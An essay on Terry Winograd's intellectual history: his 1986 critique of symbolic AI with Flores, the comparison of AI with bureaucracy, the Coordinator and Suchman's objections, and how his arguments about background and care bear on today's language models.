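# Terry Winograd's later views on the limits of AI and on human-centered computing

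## The 1986 critique of symbolic AI and the comparison with bureaucracy

Terry Winograd (born 1946) is an American computer scientist who became known for his work in artificial intelligence and later became one of its best-informed critics. As a doctoral student at MIT, he wrote SHRDLU (1968–1970), a program that followed typed English commands about a simulated table of blocks. He joined Stanford University in 1973, moved away from AI research over the next decade or so, and founded Stanford's graduate program in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers. Google co-founder Larry Page was one of his students. Since about 1990, Winograd has argued that computers should extend what people can do rather than replace them, and he has continued to comment on AI, including today's language models.

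Much of what Winograd says now goes back to a critique of symbolic AI that he worked out in the 1980s. Symbolic AI, now often called "good old-fashioned AI", was the leading approach of the time. Programmers wrote knowledge down as explicit symbols and wrote rules by hand for manipulating them. Winograd's program SHRDLU was one of the showpieces of this approach, so he was in part criticizing his own earlier work.

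### SHRDLU and its small world

strategy+business' *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?* (2017) reprints a typical session. The user tells the program to find a block taller than the one it is holding and put "it" into the box. English leaves open which block "it" is. SHRDLU answers that it takes the word to mean the taller block. A little later the user asks whether the table can pick up blocks, and the answer is no.

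SHRDLU seemed like magic in 1968, when most people still used computers through punched cards and waited a long time for a printout. It used grammar, meaning and reasoning together, so that each could inform the others. Winograd (1973) pointed out in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* that most earlier programs had handled a single component of language. SHRDLU could interpret an ambiguous phrase by checking it against what was on the table.

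That only works if the program has a full description of the table, which SHRDLU had. A toy block has a size, a shape, a color and a place, and the program needed no other information about it. The choice of blocks was partly luck. Marvin Minsky, who led AI at MIT, had suggested children's stories, which he thought would be simpler than stories for adults. Winograd told Vendelø (2002), in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*, that he had doubts and wanted something more concrete. His doubts were justified, because understanding a story about a birthday party requires what any child knows about presents, rudeness and disappointment, and nobody had listed that knowledge.

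Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert called such domains "micro worlds" and expected a big enough computer to cope with many of them together. Critics included Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, who told strategy+business that SHRDLU gave an illusion of breadth but handled only a few words and concepts. Winograd now calls that kind of criticism perfectly legitimate.

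### Dreyfus, Flores and the argument of the book

The harshest critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had compared AI to alchemy as early as 1965. Dreyfus held that the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old and that no one knew how to add it. After Winograd moved to California, he joined informal lunches at Berkeley that Dreyfus led with the philosopher John Searle. Winograd later said, in a passage Vendelø quotes, that his conversations with Dreyfus influenced a "complete shift of research direction". In an essay in Informatica's *Mind &lt;&gt; Computer* (1995), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe Winograd as one of the first to see the limits of SHRDLU and say that he began teaching the German philosopher Martin Heidegger in his computer science courses.

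The other influence was Fernando Flores, a minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile who spent three years in prison after the 1973 coup and then came to Stanford. Flores gave Winograd a book on the philosophy of science. They talked about it and decided to write a paper, which grew into a monograph and then, after ten years, into *Understanding Computers and Cognition*.

The book begins with the rationalistic tradition, its term for the view that thinking is the manipulation of representations of the world by rules. Thomas Hobbes described reasoning as a kind of addition and subtraction. Leibniz hoped that philosophers would one day settle their disputes by calculation. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, turned the idea into the hypothesis that a physical system that manipulates symbols has all it needs for general intelligence, and that anything with general intelligence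 will turn out to be such a system.

Winograd and Flores (1986) use Heidegger to oppose this view in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. On his account, people are already engaged in the world, rather than first standing apart from it, forming a picture of it and then acting on the picture. They understand what they meet against a background of shared practices and assumptions, which they rely on to understand one another and never fully state. Winograd and Flores deny that anyone could make all of this background explicit, because any statement of a piece of it needs interpreting, and the interpreter draws on more background to do so.

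Explicit descriptions have a place in this account when there is a breakdown, a moment when smooth activity fails and people notice what they had taken for granted. In Heidegger's example, a carpenter at work attends to the job and hardly notices the hammer until its head comes loose. The carpenter then sees the hammer as an object with a weight and a faulty handle. A programmer who lists the objects and properties in a domain has therefore recorded only what showed up in the breakdowns he or she could think of, and has left out the rest of the activity.

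Winograd and Flores took from the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana the idea that cognition is something living things do in the course of staying alive. On this view, an organism brings forth a world by living in it rather than carrying a copy of the world inside. If Maturana is right, a store of facts and rules is the wrong kind of thing to call a mind, however large it grows.

Winograd and Flores take their account of language from J. L. Austin and Searle. Austin noticed that people perform some actions by speaking, as when an employer gives an applicant a job by saying "You're hired." Searle extended the point to everyday acts such as asking and agreeing. Winograd and Flores conclude that talk is mostly a matter of commitment, since a speaker who makes a request, a promise or an assertion takes on commitments that others can hold the speaker to. When a program prints the words of a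 promise, it is not clear who has promised anything.

### How strong was the claim?

The book's most quoted conclusion is that "one cannot construct machines that either exhibit or successfully model intelligent behavior". Taken by itself, this rules out every kind of artificial intelligence permanently, which is hard to reconcile with other passages. In the preface, Winograd and Flores say they want to dissolve the question of whether computers can think rather than answer it, because it rests on assumptions about thought that they reject. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?* (2017), they put the central claim differently again, attributing the problem to a mistaken theory of cognition and language and saying that computers "designed on the basis of this misconception" offer little.

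The arguments support this narrower version. The points about background and breakdown count against machines that run on explicit descriptions someone has written down. They have little bearing on machines that work some other way, though the sentence about "machines" covers those too. Maturana's biology might extend the arguments to such machines, but only for readers who accept that cognition requires a living thing. Winograd told Vendelø in 2000 that his criticism in the book was directed at an assumption about symbolic processing.

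Colleagues did not take it calmly. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and then a student of Winograd's, remembers John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, saying that Winograd had gone off the deep end. McCarthy's written response was cooler and more useful. McCarthy (1986), in *Winograd's vagueness*, offered to defend the rationalistic approach, if only the authors had bothered to present an attack on it. He also conceded that some of their examples were a problem for the formal methods AI had used so far. Handling them, he thought, would take a good deal more work on non-monotonic reasoning, which is logic that allows a conclusion to lapse when new facts come in. (Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies, until it turns out that Tweety is a penguin.)

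This seems to me the real point of disagreement, and it is an easy one to miss.

 

McCarthy treats the background as a very long list that logicians have not finished formalizing. Winograd and Flores hold that it is not a list, and that further formalizing therefore will not help. Neither side could prove its case in 1986, though McCarthy had a research program whose success might have settled the dispute.

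In 1987 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published several reviews of the book, with a reply from Winograd and Flores. The reviewers included the AI researchers Stefik and Bobrow (1987) and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1987). William Clancey (1986), who worked on expert systems, had already issued his review as a Stanford report with the subtitle "a favorable interpretation". The study notes *On understanding computers and cognition* summarize the reply, with a warning that a language model edited them and may have introduced mistakes. According to these notes, the reviewers read the book in radically different ways, and Winograd and Flores took this as an example of their own theory that words call up an understanding that depends on the reader's background, rather than carrying information across. They insisted that a background is more than a set of beliefs. They also said it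 would be foolish to ignore the power of the rationalistic tradition just because nobody can define it precisely, and they quoted with approval Clancey's remark that the book was against illusion and not against technology.

This would be a weak reply to McCarthy, because a theory that explains every disagreement by the reader's background is hard to refute, and that does not count in its favor.

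### Patchwork rationalism

Winograd made the case again, with less philosophy and more engineering, in *Thinking Machines*, an essay that began as a 1987 conference paper and came out in 1991. Informatica reprinted it in 1995, and the issue's editors thought that Dreyfus and Winograd had been right. The essay is mostly about expert systems, programs meant to do a specialist's work by applying many "if… then" rules.

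Winograd calls the approach behind expert systems "patchwork rationalism". The builders of these systems had given up Descartes's ambition to reason from truths that no one could doubt. They collected thousands of small rules from interviews with experts, from common sense and from trial and error, knowing that each rule held only in some situations, and they judged the result by whether the program's output seemed appropriate. They hoped that rules written for different cases would together cover cases that nobody had considered.

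Winograd thinks the people who write a program's rules will often fail to foresee the situations it has to deal with. Someone who writes rules for dealing with acid spills may not think of rain leaking into the building, or of a bottle with the wrong label. A human expert would fall back on common sense, but the program goes on applying its rules. To show how much effort such programs take, Winograd cites CADUCEUS, a medical diagnosis program with 500 disease profiles and 6,500 rules about symptoms. After fifteen years of development it was still not on the market, and according to one report, it correctly diagnosed 75% of carefully selected test cases. He plainly regards this as a poor result, and it may have been, but the figure is hard to interpret because he does not say how doctors did on the same cases.

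His better example is the word "eating". A doctor asks a nurse, "Is the patient eating?" If the doctor wants to examine the patient, the question is whether the patient is eating right now. If the patient has anorexia, it is about the past day, and after an operation it may be about whether the patient has taken anything by mouth. The nurse answers the right question without noticing that it could mean anything else. In a program, however, the symbol "Eating" has to mean the same thing in every rule where it occurs.

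Suppose the staff of a surgical ward want to know which patients have started eating again. Someone writes a rule that if a patient's meal tray comes back empty, the patient is eating. Someone else writes a rule that if a patient is eating, the program should recommend removing the feeding tube. Both rules are sensible on that ward. Then a girl with anorexia arrives, hides her dinner in a bag and sends back an empty tray. The program concludes that she is eating and recommends removing the tube. A nurse would have looked in the bag, because a nurse knows what anorexia is and why the staff need to know whether she is eating.

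The programmers can add a rule about hidden food. They can also split "Eating" into several narrower terms, a repair Winograd discusses. This works for the cases they foresee. But somebody has to decide which new term fits a given patient, and a rule for deciding that will contain further terms that need interpreting. It can also be very hard to trace an error to a particular rule, since the error may come from a chance combination of rules that are useful elsewhere.

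For the same reason, he argues, such programs do best in narrow domains that need little common sense, such as board games and some kinds of technical analysis. He quotes the computer scientist Anatol Holt, who said that a brilliant chess move made while the house is burning down is not a sign of intelligence. Most work in medicine, law or business is not like chess, and if it is narrowed until it is, the program may give correct answers to questions that do not matter. Winograd worries in particular that if hospitals use such programs to evaluate doctors, the doctors will gradually adjust their practice to what the programs can count.

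One of Winograd's complaints proves less than he suggests. He writes that no amount of refinement can guarantee that a system of this kind will never break down. His example is a power plant where no one thought of a rule for a failure during a routine test of the emergency system. That is true, but it is also true of human operators. The relevant comparison is how often and how badly each fails, and the essay has no figures on this.

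### The bureaucracy of mind

Winograd sums up these failings by saying that the techniques of AI are to the mind what bureaucracy is to dealings between people. The comparison also acknowledges AI's strengths. The sociologist Max Weber had praised bureaucracy for its speed, precision and predictability, and for keeping love and hatred out of official business. Bureaucracy and expert systems both get their advantages by replacing judgment with explicit rules, and *Thinking Machines* accepts that both work well where the world is stable and exceptions are rare.

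Bureaucracies and symbolic AI programs also fail in the same way, when a case doesn't fit their rules. A person with an unusual problem, for example, may find that a government office's form has no box for it. Simon, writing with James March about organizations, had observed that reliance on rules makes behavior rigid and causes difficulties with clients. Winograd finds it ironic that Simon saw this in offices and yet expected rule-following machines to adapt to their surroundings. Offices still function because their staff know a great deal that isn't in the rules and bend them when they have to, but a program has only the rules.

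The loss of commitment troubles Winograd most. The clerk says "I just follow the rules", and the user of an expert system can say "That's what the knowledge base says." The person who wrote a rule could not foresee this case and so cannot answer for it, while the person who applies the rule did not write it and may not know how the program reached its conclusion. "The result belongs to no one," Winograd writes. This objection applies even to a program that is right nearly every time, because it would still be unclear who answers for its mistakes.

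Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer whom Winograd quotes as an enthusiast for expert systems, replied to critics of "strong AI" in the same issue of Informatica. Michie thought their description fitted only one school of AI, which had flourished in the United States between about 1965 and 1985. Alan Turing had never proposed writing all of a machine's knowledge by hand. He estimated in 1950 that this would take about sixty people fifty years, and suggested building a machine that could learn instead.

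Winograd partly agrees. In the essay he says that whether a machine could be intelligent depends on what one means by a machine. If the word covers every physical device that obeys the laws of nature, then the brain is a machine, and the answer for a materialist is yes. He is strongly skeptical only about machines that work by manipulating symbols, which is a much weaker claim than the 1986 sentence. He even allows that the problems with representation and narrow domains "need not apply" to a system that has developed through experience, which was the hope of the researchers then reviving neural networks. He was not impressed by the networks they had and called the approach a brash and unproved hypothesis, but he did not rule it out. Dreyfus had compared AI to alchemy, and Winograd points out that lead can in fact be turned into gold, with a particle accelerator, though the alchemists were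 nowhere near knowing how.

In the meantime, Winograd wrote, it was better to think of the computer as a language machine, a medium like writing, through which people make requests and promises to each other. He and Flores had already tried this out in an office program called the Coordinator.

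## Designing computers to support people instead of replacing them

Winograd and Flores ended their 1986 book by saying that its theory should guide the design of computer systems. Winograd told Vendelø that this was a kind of open promissory note, and that it led him into human-computer interaction. For about five years he had no name for his work. He had left AI and was writing something like philosophy, but he was not a philosopher. He could not offer computer science students a graduate program in that kind of reflection, because they needed something concrete to apply it to.

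Looking back, he thought he had been doing HCI all along without realizing it. He had worked on language partly to understand how people use it and partly to make computers easier to use, and he came to see that a computer could be easy to use without handling ordinary language. He also saw that he could use much of the research on human thinking to design computers for people instead of to imitate them. For example, an AI researcher might use a study of how many items people can keep in mind at once to write a program with a memory like ours, while a designer might use it to decide how many choices to put on a screen.

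### Augmentation

Augmentation means using computers to extend what people can do rather than to do it for them. The idea is much older than Winograd's change of direction. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed a research program to make people better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems. Meanwhile, John McCarthy was setting up Stanford's AI laboratory, which aimed to build a thinking machine within a decade. The two laboratories were on either side of the university, as Roland Berger's *Two computer scientists, two visions* recounts. Winograd worked in McCarthy's laboratory when he came to Stanford in 1973.

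The line between augmenting people and replacing them is not sharp. A spreadsheet takes over an accountant's arithmetic and also makes the accountant more capable. Nearly every useful tool does some task that a person used to do, so a designer who favors augmentation still has to decide which tasks to give the computer and which to leave to the user.

Winograd favors designing computers to support people for two separate reasons. The first comes from the 1986 critique: if symbolic AI cannot supply the background that people bring to their work, it makes sense to leave the people in charge. The second is about values, and would hold even if AI turned out to work very well. He told Vendelø that Marvin Minsky treated higher intelligence as worth pursuing for its own sake, while he himself put other human values first.

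### Designers and engineers

In 1996 Winograd and three colleagues published *Bringing Design to Software*, a collection of views from leading software designers. He summarized his own view in *From Computing Machinery to Interaction Design* (1997). An engineer can often quantify a tradeoff, such as a material's strength against its cost, but a designer's tradeoffs depend on what people need, want and value, and these are hard even to identify. For an office building, a civil engineer asks whether it will stand up, while an architect asks whether people will stop and talk in the common areas or walk past them. Architects learn to judge this in studios, by making and criticizing designs more than by applying formulas.

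Winograd thought software needed people trained the way architects are, because users live in a program as well as operate it. He felt that he was at his office when he connected his laptop from a hotel room, but not when he was sitting in the office and the computer was down. He called the place where people, machines and networks meet an "interspace", to distinguish it from the interface between one person and one machine. The people building websites in the mid-1990s lacked the training he had in mind. Graphic designers knew how to lay out a page and programmers knew how to build software, but neither group had studied interaction.

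Winograd predicted that computing would grow while computer science narrowed, and that a separate profession of interaction design would take over much of the work concerned with people. That has largely happened. He was also right to warn that the social effects would be the hardest to foresee. He wrote that experts on cars in the early twentieth century might have predicted better engines and brakes but missed freeways and the decline of the inner city.

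Some of his evidence is now out of date. He pointed out that most AI companies had faded away while Netscape, which made web browsers, and Yahoo, which made an index of the web, were booming, and took this as a sign that the computer's future lay more in communication between people than in intelligent machines. AI companies are now at the center of the industry. Winograd accepts this, and told The Almanac, a local newspaper, that AI is now at the center of human-computer interaction too, because people are using it to interact with computers.

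### Two ways of understanding users

In 2006 Winograd returned to the relation between AI and human-computer interaction (HCI) in a short paper, *Shifting Viewpoints*. He had seen his move from AI to HCI as "a battle between two competing philosophies" (quoted in the blog post *Terry Winograd's Shift from AI to HCI*, 2011). But he thought a deeper division lay between the rationalistic approach, which models a person as a cognitive machine, and the design approach, which looks at how a person interacts with their surroundings.

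The division between rationalistic and design approaches exists within both AI and HCI. An HCI researcher who calculates how fast an idealized user will find a menu item is working in the rationalistic way. An AI researcher who gives people a rough speech recognizer, watches what they do with it and then changes it is working as a designer. When real users do something unexpected, the first researcher will usually try to improve the model of the user, while the second will ask what the users were trying to do and may conclude that the system is solving the wrong problem.

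Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, used a study of a Norwegian hospital ward for children with respiratory problems. On one fairly quiet day, the nurses took from 9:30 a.m. to 1:25 p.m. to check their records of medicines against each other. At most thirty minutes of this was effective paperwork. They spent the rest waiting for papers that someone else was using, or for a colleague who had been interrupted.

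Even in those thirty minutes, the nurses spent most of their time in small conversations that the records had prompted. They told each other how the patients were doing, settled which of two conflicting entries was right, remembered a test that someone had forgotten and asked why a medicine had not arrived. Anyone who thinks of the nurses as processing information will want to automate the whole procedure, and Winograd warned that an automatic check could do away with these conversations. He did not object to computers on the ward, as long as the designers noticed the conversations and gave the nurses another occasion for them. Nobody had built such a system there, so the example shows how a designer would think, but not whether the result would be better.

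### A request in the Coordinator

Action Technologies sold The Coordinator, a program for IBM personal computers. It looked something like email, but its basic unit was the conversation rather than the message. Winograd and Flores based it on their view that people at work mostly coordinate by making and keeping commitments.

Suppose Ana wants Ben to send her a report by Friday. She chooses "Request" from a menu, and the program gives her a form with spaces for Ben's name, anyone who should get a copy, the general area of work and a short description of the action. Under the prompt "What is your request?" she types an ordinary sentence. She can also enter dates for Ben's answer, for finishing the job and for an alert. She asks him to answer by Wednesday and finish by Friday.

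The program treats her message as a request because she has said that it is one, without trying to understand her sentence. Winograd called this a key design issue, because people should interpret the language and the program should deal only with the structure they declare. Someone could send a colleague they often have lunch with the one-word request "Noon?", which an expert system would need rules to interpret.

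When Ben answers, he can choose from a menu to promise, make a counter-offer or decline. He can also say he will decide by a certain day, or write a free-form note. If he chooses "Promise", the program supplies "I promise to do as you request", which he can edit or send as it is. Once he has sent the promise, he can no longer decline, but he can report that the job is complete or cancel his promise, with or without making a new one.

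On Friday Ben sends the report and chooses "Report-completion". The conversation is still open, because it is up to Ana to say whether she is satisfied. If the March figures are missing, she can reject his report of completion, which returns the conversation to the stage where Ben has promised the report but not delivered it. If she accepts, the conversation closes. A conversation can also close without anyone being satisfied, as when Ben cancels.

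The software kept track of what kind of step each person had taken, what each could do next and when things were due. Ben could call up a list of his promises, and Ana a list of requests that nobody had answered. The program made it harder for them to forget what Ben had said, but it could not check whether he was writing the report or whether it was any good, and it could not make him keep his word.

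Topos Institute's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025) gives ride-sharing apps as a present-day example of the same idea. A passenger's request and a driver's promise coordinate their actions.

### Suchman's objection

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who had reviewed the 1986 book and worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, distrusted the menus. In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (Suchman, 1993), a conference paper that appeared in a journal the next year, she argued that such categories serve to discipline the people who have to use them. She asked why computer scientists should supply new categories when workers already have their own subtle ways of sorting out what they say to each other.

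Part of her case came from detailed studies of conversation, which show that a speaker's intention can take shape during an exchange. Ana might mention that she has a meeting on Friday, and Ben might offer to send the report. It is hard to say when Ana made a request, or whether she made one. With the Coordinator, she has to decide whether she is making a request before she writes. The program also keeps a record, which someone can later use to hold Ben to account.

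Suchman also drew on what the designers themselves had written. Flores, Winograd and two colleagues had said in 1988 that the Coordinator worked best where people were fairly confident of their position and power, and she concluded that it was a tool for reproducing an organization's existing order. Field studies had also found that people used the features they liked and ignored others. To Suchman, this suggested that the program succeeded because it was adaptable, not because of the theory behind it. She may well be right, but the finding also weakens her own argument, because the discipline the program imposed can't have been very strict if people could ignore it.

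In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* (1994), published in the same journal, Winograd replied that he and Flores had never claimed their categories captured everything in a conversation. They were asking, "How do you design to augment people's capacity to act?" He argued that programs need explicit categories, just as civil engineers need a classification of building materials, and that nobody thinks this classification is all there is to know about architecture.

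Suchman had compared the program to a bookkeeper's ledger, and Winograd thought the comparison was apt. His grandfather had started a small business, paying for things out of his pocket and putting his customers' money back into the same pocket. This worked well until the business grew and both he and the tax authorities needed proper accounts. A company with 10,000 employees around the world could not work if each of them kept accounts in their own way. Shared rules of bookkeeping make it possible for strangers to do business, and Winograd thought that shared categories for requests and promises could do the same.

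Winograd may have conceded a little more with this story than he meant to. He mentions that his grandfather became more cautious about people putting money in their pockets once he had an employee or two. Accounts help people coordinate, and they also help an owner watch the staff. Winograd says this kind of structure does not come from authoritarian motives. That may be true, but Suchman worried about what managers could do with it, whatever anyone's motives.

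He did agree with her that explicit commitments suit some organizations better than others, that the people who do the work must help describe it, and that it is dangerous to believe any description captures what matters to them. He also reported that the technology had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. People used to paper forms tended to find it helpful, while people used to informal email tended to find it an imposition. He gave no figures, but if the pattern is right, the same program can augment one group of workers and discipline another.

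Winograd's own comparison of AI with bureaucracy raises a harder problem, because the Coordinator also sorts human dealings into a fixed set of categories. He could answer that a person using the Coordinator chooses the category and takes responsibility for the choice, whereas nobody answers for the conclusions of an expert system. That is a real difference, but it depends on people being free to choose. Ben's menu includes "Decline" even when the request comes from his boss, but the consequences may keep him from selecting it, and Winograd had said in 1987 that the scheme does not deal with the consequences of people's acts. Suchman's objection is strongest here. In *Speech Acts and Voices* (1995), her response to Winograd and others, she took it as a premise that people who design such systems are also designing the life of an organization.

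The two were political allies and founding members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which opposed the military misuse of computing. Winograd was its national president. On October 10, 2025, they met at Stanford for a public conversation about their old debate, the group, and what both have to offer in the present state of AI. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, announced the event under the title *Generative Frictions*.

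### Efficiency or commitment

Another critic, Evgeny Morozov, who writes on technology and politics, thought the Coordinator had a deeper problem than its menus. In *The AI We Deserve*, an essay for Boston Review, Morozov (2024) credited Winograd with turning from imitating human intelligence to enhancing it, but thought he had not gone far enough. In his view, the Coordinator still helped people reach defined goals, often their managers' goals, and so served what he calls the "Efficiency Lobby" of corporations, government offices and the military. He allowed that a social movement could have used it too. His main complaint was that Winograd and Flores, like the AI researchers they had left behind, still thought of computers as a means of solving problems.

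Winograd's reply, *Machines of Caring Grace*, appeared alongside Morozov's essay. He admitted that the sellers of the Coordinator had promised efficiency, but wrote that its purpose was to get people to recognize and express their commitments to one another, so that they could concentrate on what they were creating together. He also thought Morozov had left out care by setting efficiency against playfulness, and he named Engelbart's augmentation as the goal. Morozov responded that he had never wanted a life without goals and that care was central to his view too.

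Winograd is probably right about what he and Flores intended. But efficiency was more than a sales pitch. In his 1987 paper, Winograd recommends their approach for building systems that are "effective in getting work done", and says that choosing from the menus is often more efficient than typing. The two aims are also compatible, since a manager may want a culture of commitment precisely because people who keep their promises get more done, and the theory does not specify who should benefit.

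### Stanford and Google

Winograd had more influence as a teacher than through the Coordinator. He created and directed Stanford's HCI group and was on the founding faculty of its design institute, known as the d.school. *Terry Winograd's Shift from AI to HCI* describes two of the group's projects that are good examples of augmentation, because a person still did the designing. A toolkit called d.tools let designers quickly build prototypes of physical devices and study how they behaved. Blueprint put a web search for example code inside the programmer's editor, so programmers could build and compare several designs.

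Augmentation can include AI. According to strategy+business, Winograd helped a student named Voss find a place at Stanford's medical school for research on an app that helps autistic people relate better to others. Winograd also advised Larry Page. Page has said that he had about ten possible thesis topics, and that Winograd picked out the link structure of the web and encouraged him to pursue it. Winograd helped lead Stanford's Digital Libraries project, from which Google grew, and later consulted for the company.

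Early Google was a strong case for augmentation. It ranked web pages largely by the links other people had made to them, so its results drew on many human judgments about what was worth reading. The user asked a question, and the program found pages on a scale nobody could have matched by hand. The user then chose which pages to read and decided what to believe.

Google's later record is more mixed. Advertising gave the company a reason to care about where people clicked as well as whether they found what they needed. Google has also become a leading developer of AI, and its search page often shows an answer written by a language model above the links. This saves users time, but it takes over much of the reading and comparing that they used to do themselves.

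Winograd told The Almanac that productivity gains can enhance jobs, degrade them or replace them, and that which of these happens is an economic and business decision. Google's history supports him, but it is only partly reassuring for advocates of augmentation. It shows that a company can become very rich by extending what people can do, but that this gives it no particular reason to avoid replacing them.

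## Machine learning, general AI and how far the 1986 critique holds

Winograd argued for computers that support people partly on the grounds that symbolic AI could not do what people do. This argument was weakening by 2000, because some of the most successful AI programs no longer ran on hand-written rules. He has had to explain several times since then what he thinks of these programs.

### The forecasts of 2000 and 2017

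Winograd told Vendelø in February 2000 that the motion of molecules in his brain could explain everything that went on in his mind. He called thinking "purely a mechanical process". But he did not believe that his brain activates anything like a computer's symbol for "dog" when he thinks about a dog. Someone who holds both views can reject symbolic AI but cannot easily say that no machine will ever think, and Winograd said that AI "will happen".

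Winograd expected general AI to take a long time and to come out of biology, not "more computer development". He said a scientist two hundred years ago might have built models of the brain but would not have got far without the background knowledge, and he thought AI was still in roughly that position. If he were starting out again, he might go into neuroscience, and after another 10, 20 or 50 years of great research somebody might be able to put the pieces together. Even then, he expected people to combine living and artificial parts, or alter real brains genetically and chemically, before anyone built a mind from scratch.

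His forecast for the next twenty years was more modest, and it turned out better. In his student days people had argued heatedly over whether a computer needed full logical understanding to recognize speech, because many phrases sound alike and only the meaning tells them apart. By 2000, dictation programs were reaching accuracies of up to 90% without any logical understanding. Winograd thought vision and other tasks would go the same way. Engineers would throw enough data and processing power at them to do an acceptable job, and nobody would learn much about how people do it. (When he was a student at MIT's AI laboratory, he recalled, nobody there even mentioned statistics.)

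That is a good description of what happened to speech and image recognition over the following two decades. He expected success in separate applications and did not foresee how general the results would be. A single large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can translate, write programs and prove theorems. The forecast about biology has done badly. Neural networks are loosely inspired by the brain, but engineers improved them mainly through computer development, with more data, faster chips and better training methods. Winograd could answer that he meant a mind like a person's, and that nobody has built one. He had also said that people usually don't see a breakthrough before it happens.

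By 2017 Winograd was more cautious about predicting either success or failure. In The Outline's *Is artificial intelligence going off the rails?*, he called himself "agnostic" on whether current techniques would lead to general AI, meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. He repeated that a machine that reproduced the brain's physical structure could in principle be just like a person. He said current techniques were not close to that, and that everybody knows a brain does not learn from trillions of examples. This is a good reason to think that the machines work differently from us, but it is little evidence of how far they can go, as his own remarks in 2000 show. He had named chess as a task that people once took for proof of deep AI and that processing power was about to handle.

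### What the book had ruled out

In the same interview with The Outline, thirty years after *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Winograd said that he and Flores had criticized the representational approach to AI in the book but had not taken a position on "whether, in general principles, there could be an AI".

The book's most quoted sentence denies that anyone can construct machines that exhibit intelligent behavior. One could read "machines" as "machines of the present kind", and Winograd's next major essay on the subject, *Thinking Machines*, supports this reading, since its abstract limits its criticism to artificial intelligence "as now conceived". But sympathetic readers took the sentence literally. *Two Decades Of The Languageaction Perspective* (2013) reports that the book concluded software is unlikely ever to exhibit intelligent behavior, and adds that machines built to process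 symbols independently of context "have no hope of becoming experts".

It would have been simpler for Winograd to say that he and Flores had overstated their case.

### The argument from care

Since 2024 he has shifted the emphasis of his argument to care. Morozov had called for computers that foster kinds of intelligence not aimed at solving problems. Winograd's reply to Morozov, *Machines of Caring Grace*, gives an early example of such a machine, the Musicolour, which Gordon Pask and Robin McKinnon-Wood built in 1953. It turned a musician's playing into a visual display and adapted to the player, who adapted to it in turn. Winograd liked the example but thought it missed the point, because he did not want a world full of "uncaring playful machines" any more than one full of uncaring efficient ones.

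Winograd uses "care" to mean having things matter to you. He says that it "is not a form of intelligence" but a foundation of human meaning, so adding more intelligence, or a different kind, does not produce it. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". Winograd says this is just as true of LLMs as of the symbolic programs Haugeland had in mind.

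The reply also changes the emphasis of Winograd's old comparison between AI and bureaucracy. In 1991 he stressed that rules break down in cases nobody foresaw. Now he describes an official who says that he understands your concern, but the rules are the rules. The official may be applying the rules correctly, but without any regard for the life of the person affected. Bureaucracies exclude such regard on purpose, to keep personal judgment out of decisions, and this may protect an applicant whom the official dislikes. Winograd objects that they exclude it even when the decision determines the course of someone's life.

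He returned to this theme in April 2025, in a talk at Berkeley on what computers can and still can't do. In May he joined an online session on how well the book's arguments hold up against deep learning. The announcement, SSIR's *How Do We Stay Human in the Age of AI?* (2025), acknowledges AI's "remarkable successes" but describes its methods as disconnected from human concerns. In *What's up with AI*, slides for a talk that October, Winograd (2025) listed ten differences that people have proposed between humans and computers, including consciousness, understanding and desire. The next slide repeats the list and adds only "Care", which another slide traces to "life with intrinsic uncertainty".

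The slides quote Rousse and Spivak, who define care as something people do and are, unlike a set of values they could write down. Their examples include raising a child and healing a conflict with a friend, neither of which has a best solution that someone could find and then be done with.

The arguments of the 1980s were about what programs would be unable to do, so later programs could test them. Winograd now argues from care, claiming that nothing matters to a computer. That claim is compatible with almost any performance, which makes it easier to defend but less useful for predicting where AI will fail.

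### Rules, background and the councilmen

The 1986 critique's claim that explicit rules would not lead to a command of ordinary language has lasted better than its other claims. The programs that now handle language well learned to do so from text, and nobody wrote down the rules they follow. Winograd had run into the difficulty himself. Riegler notes in *Konstruierte Illusionen*, a German chapter on the 1986 book, that Winograd's *Language as a Cognitive Process* never got past its first volume, which dealt with syntax.

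As Riegler puts it, the claim about background is that no collection of propositions can capture what people rely on to understand one another. In one of the book's examples, a person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is literally true, but anyone who has been thirsty knows it is the wrong one. McCarthy said he especially liked this example.

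Winograd had thought of a sharper test in 1972. In its best-known form, the city councilmen refuse the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers must be using some knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

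In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a set of such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test and called it the Winograd Schema Challenge. The pairing was meant to defeat shortcuts. For example, a program that always picked the nearest noun would get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. At a contest in 2016 the best entry scored 58%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Kocijan and colleagues recount that several systems built on language models had passed 90% by 2019, but they do not conclude that the systems had acquired common sense. One problem was that some of the sentences contained statistical clues to the answer that their writers had not noticed.

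That doubt was reasonable for the systems of 2019, which had been trained specially for this kind of puzzle. It is much harder to defend for current models, which handle pronouns and questions about refrigerators in the middle of conversations on any subject.

People seldom write that councils worry about public order, but they assume it when they write about councils. A language model that adjusts billions of numbers to predict the next word in such texts has to pick up a good deal of this background, even though nobody could state it. Winograd and Flores were right that McCarthy's logicians would not capture the background by extending their list, but McCarthy was right that a machine could acquire it. Neither side in 1986 seems to have expected that both claims would hold.

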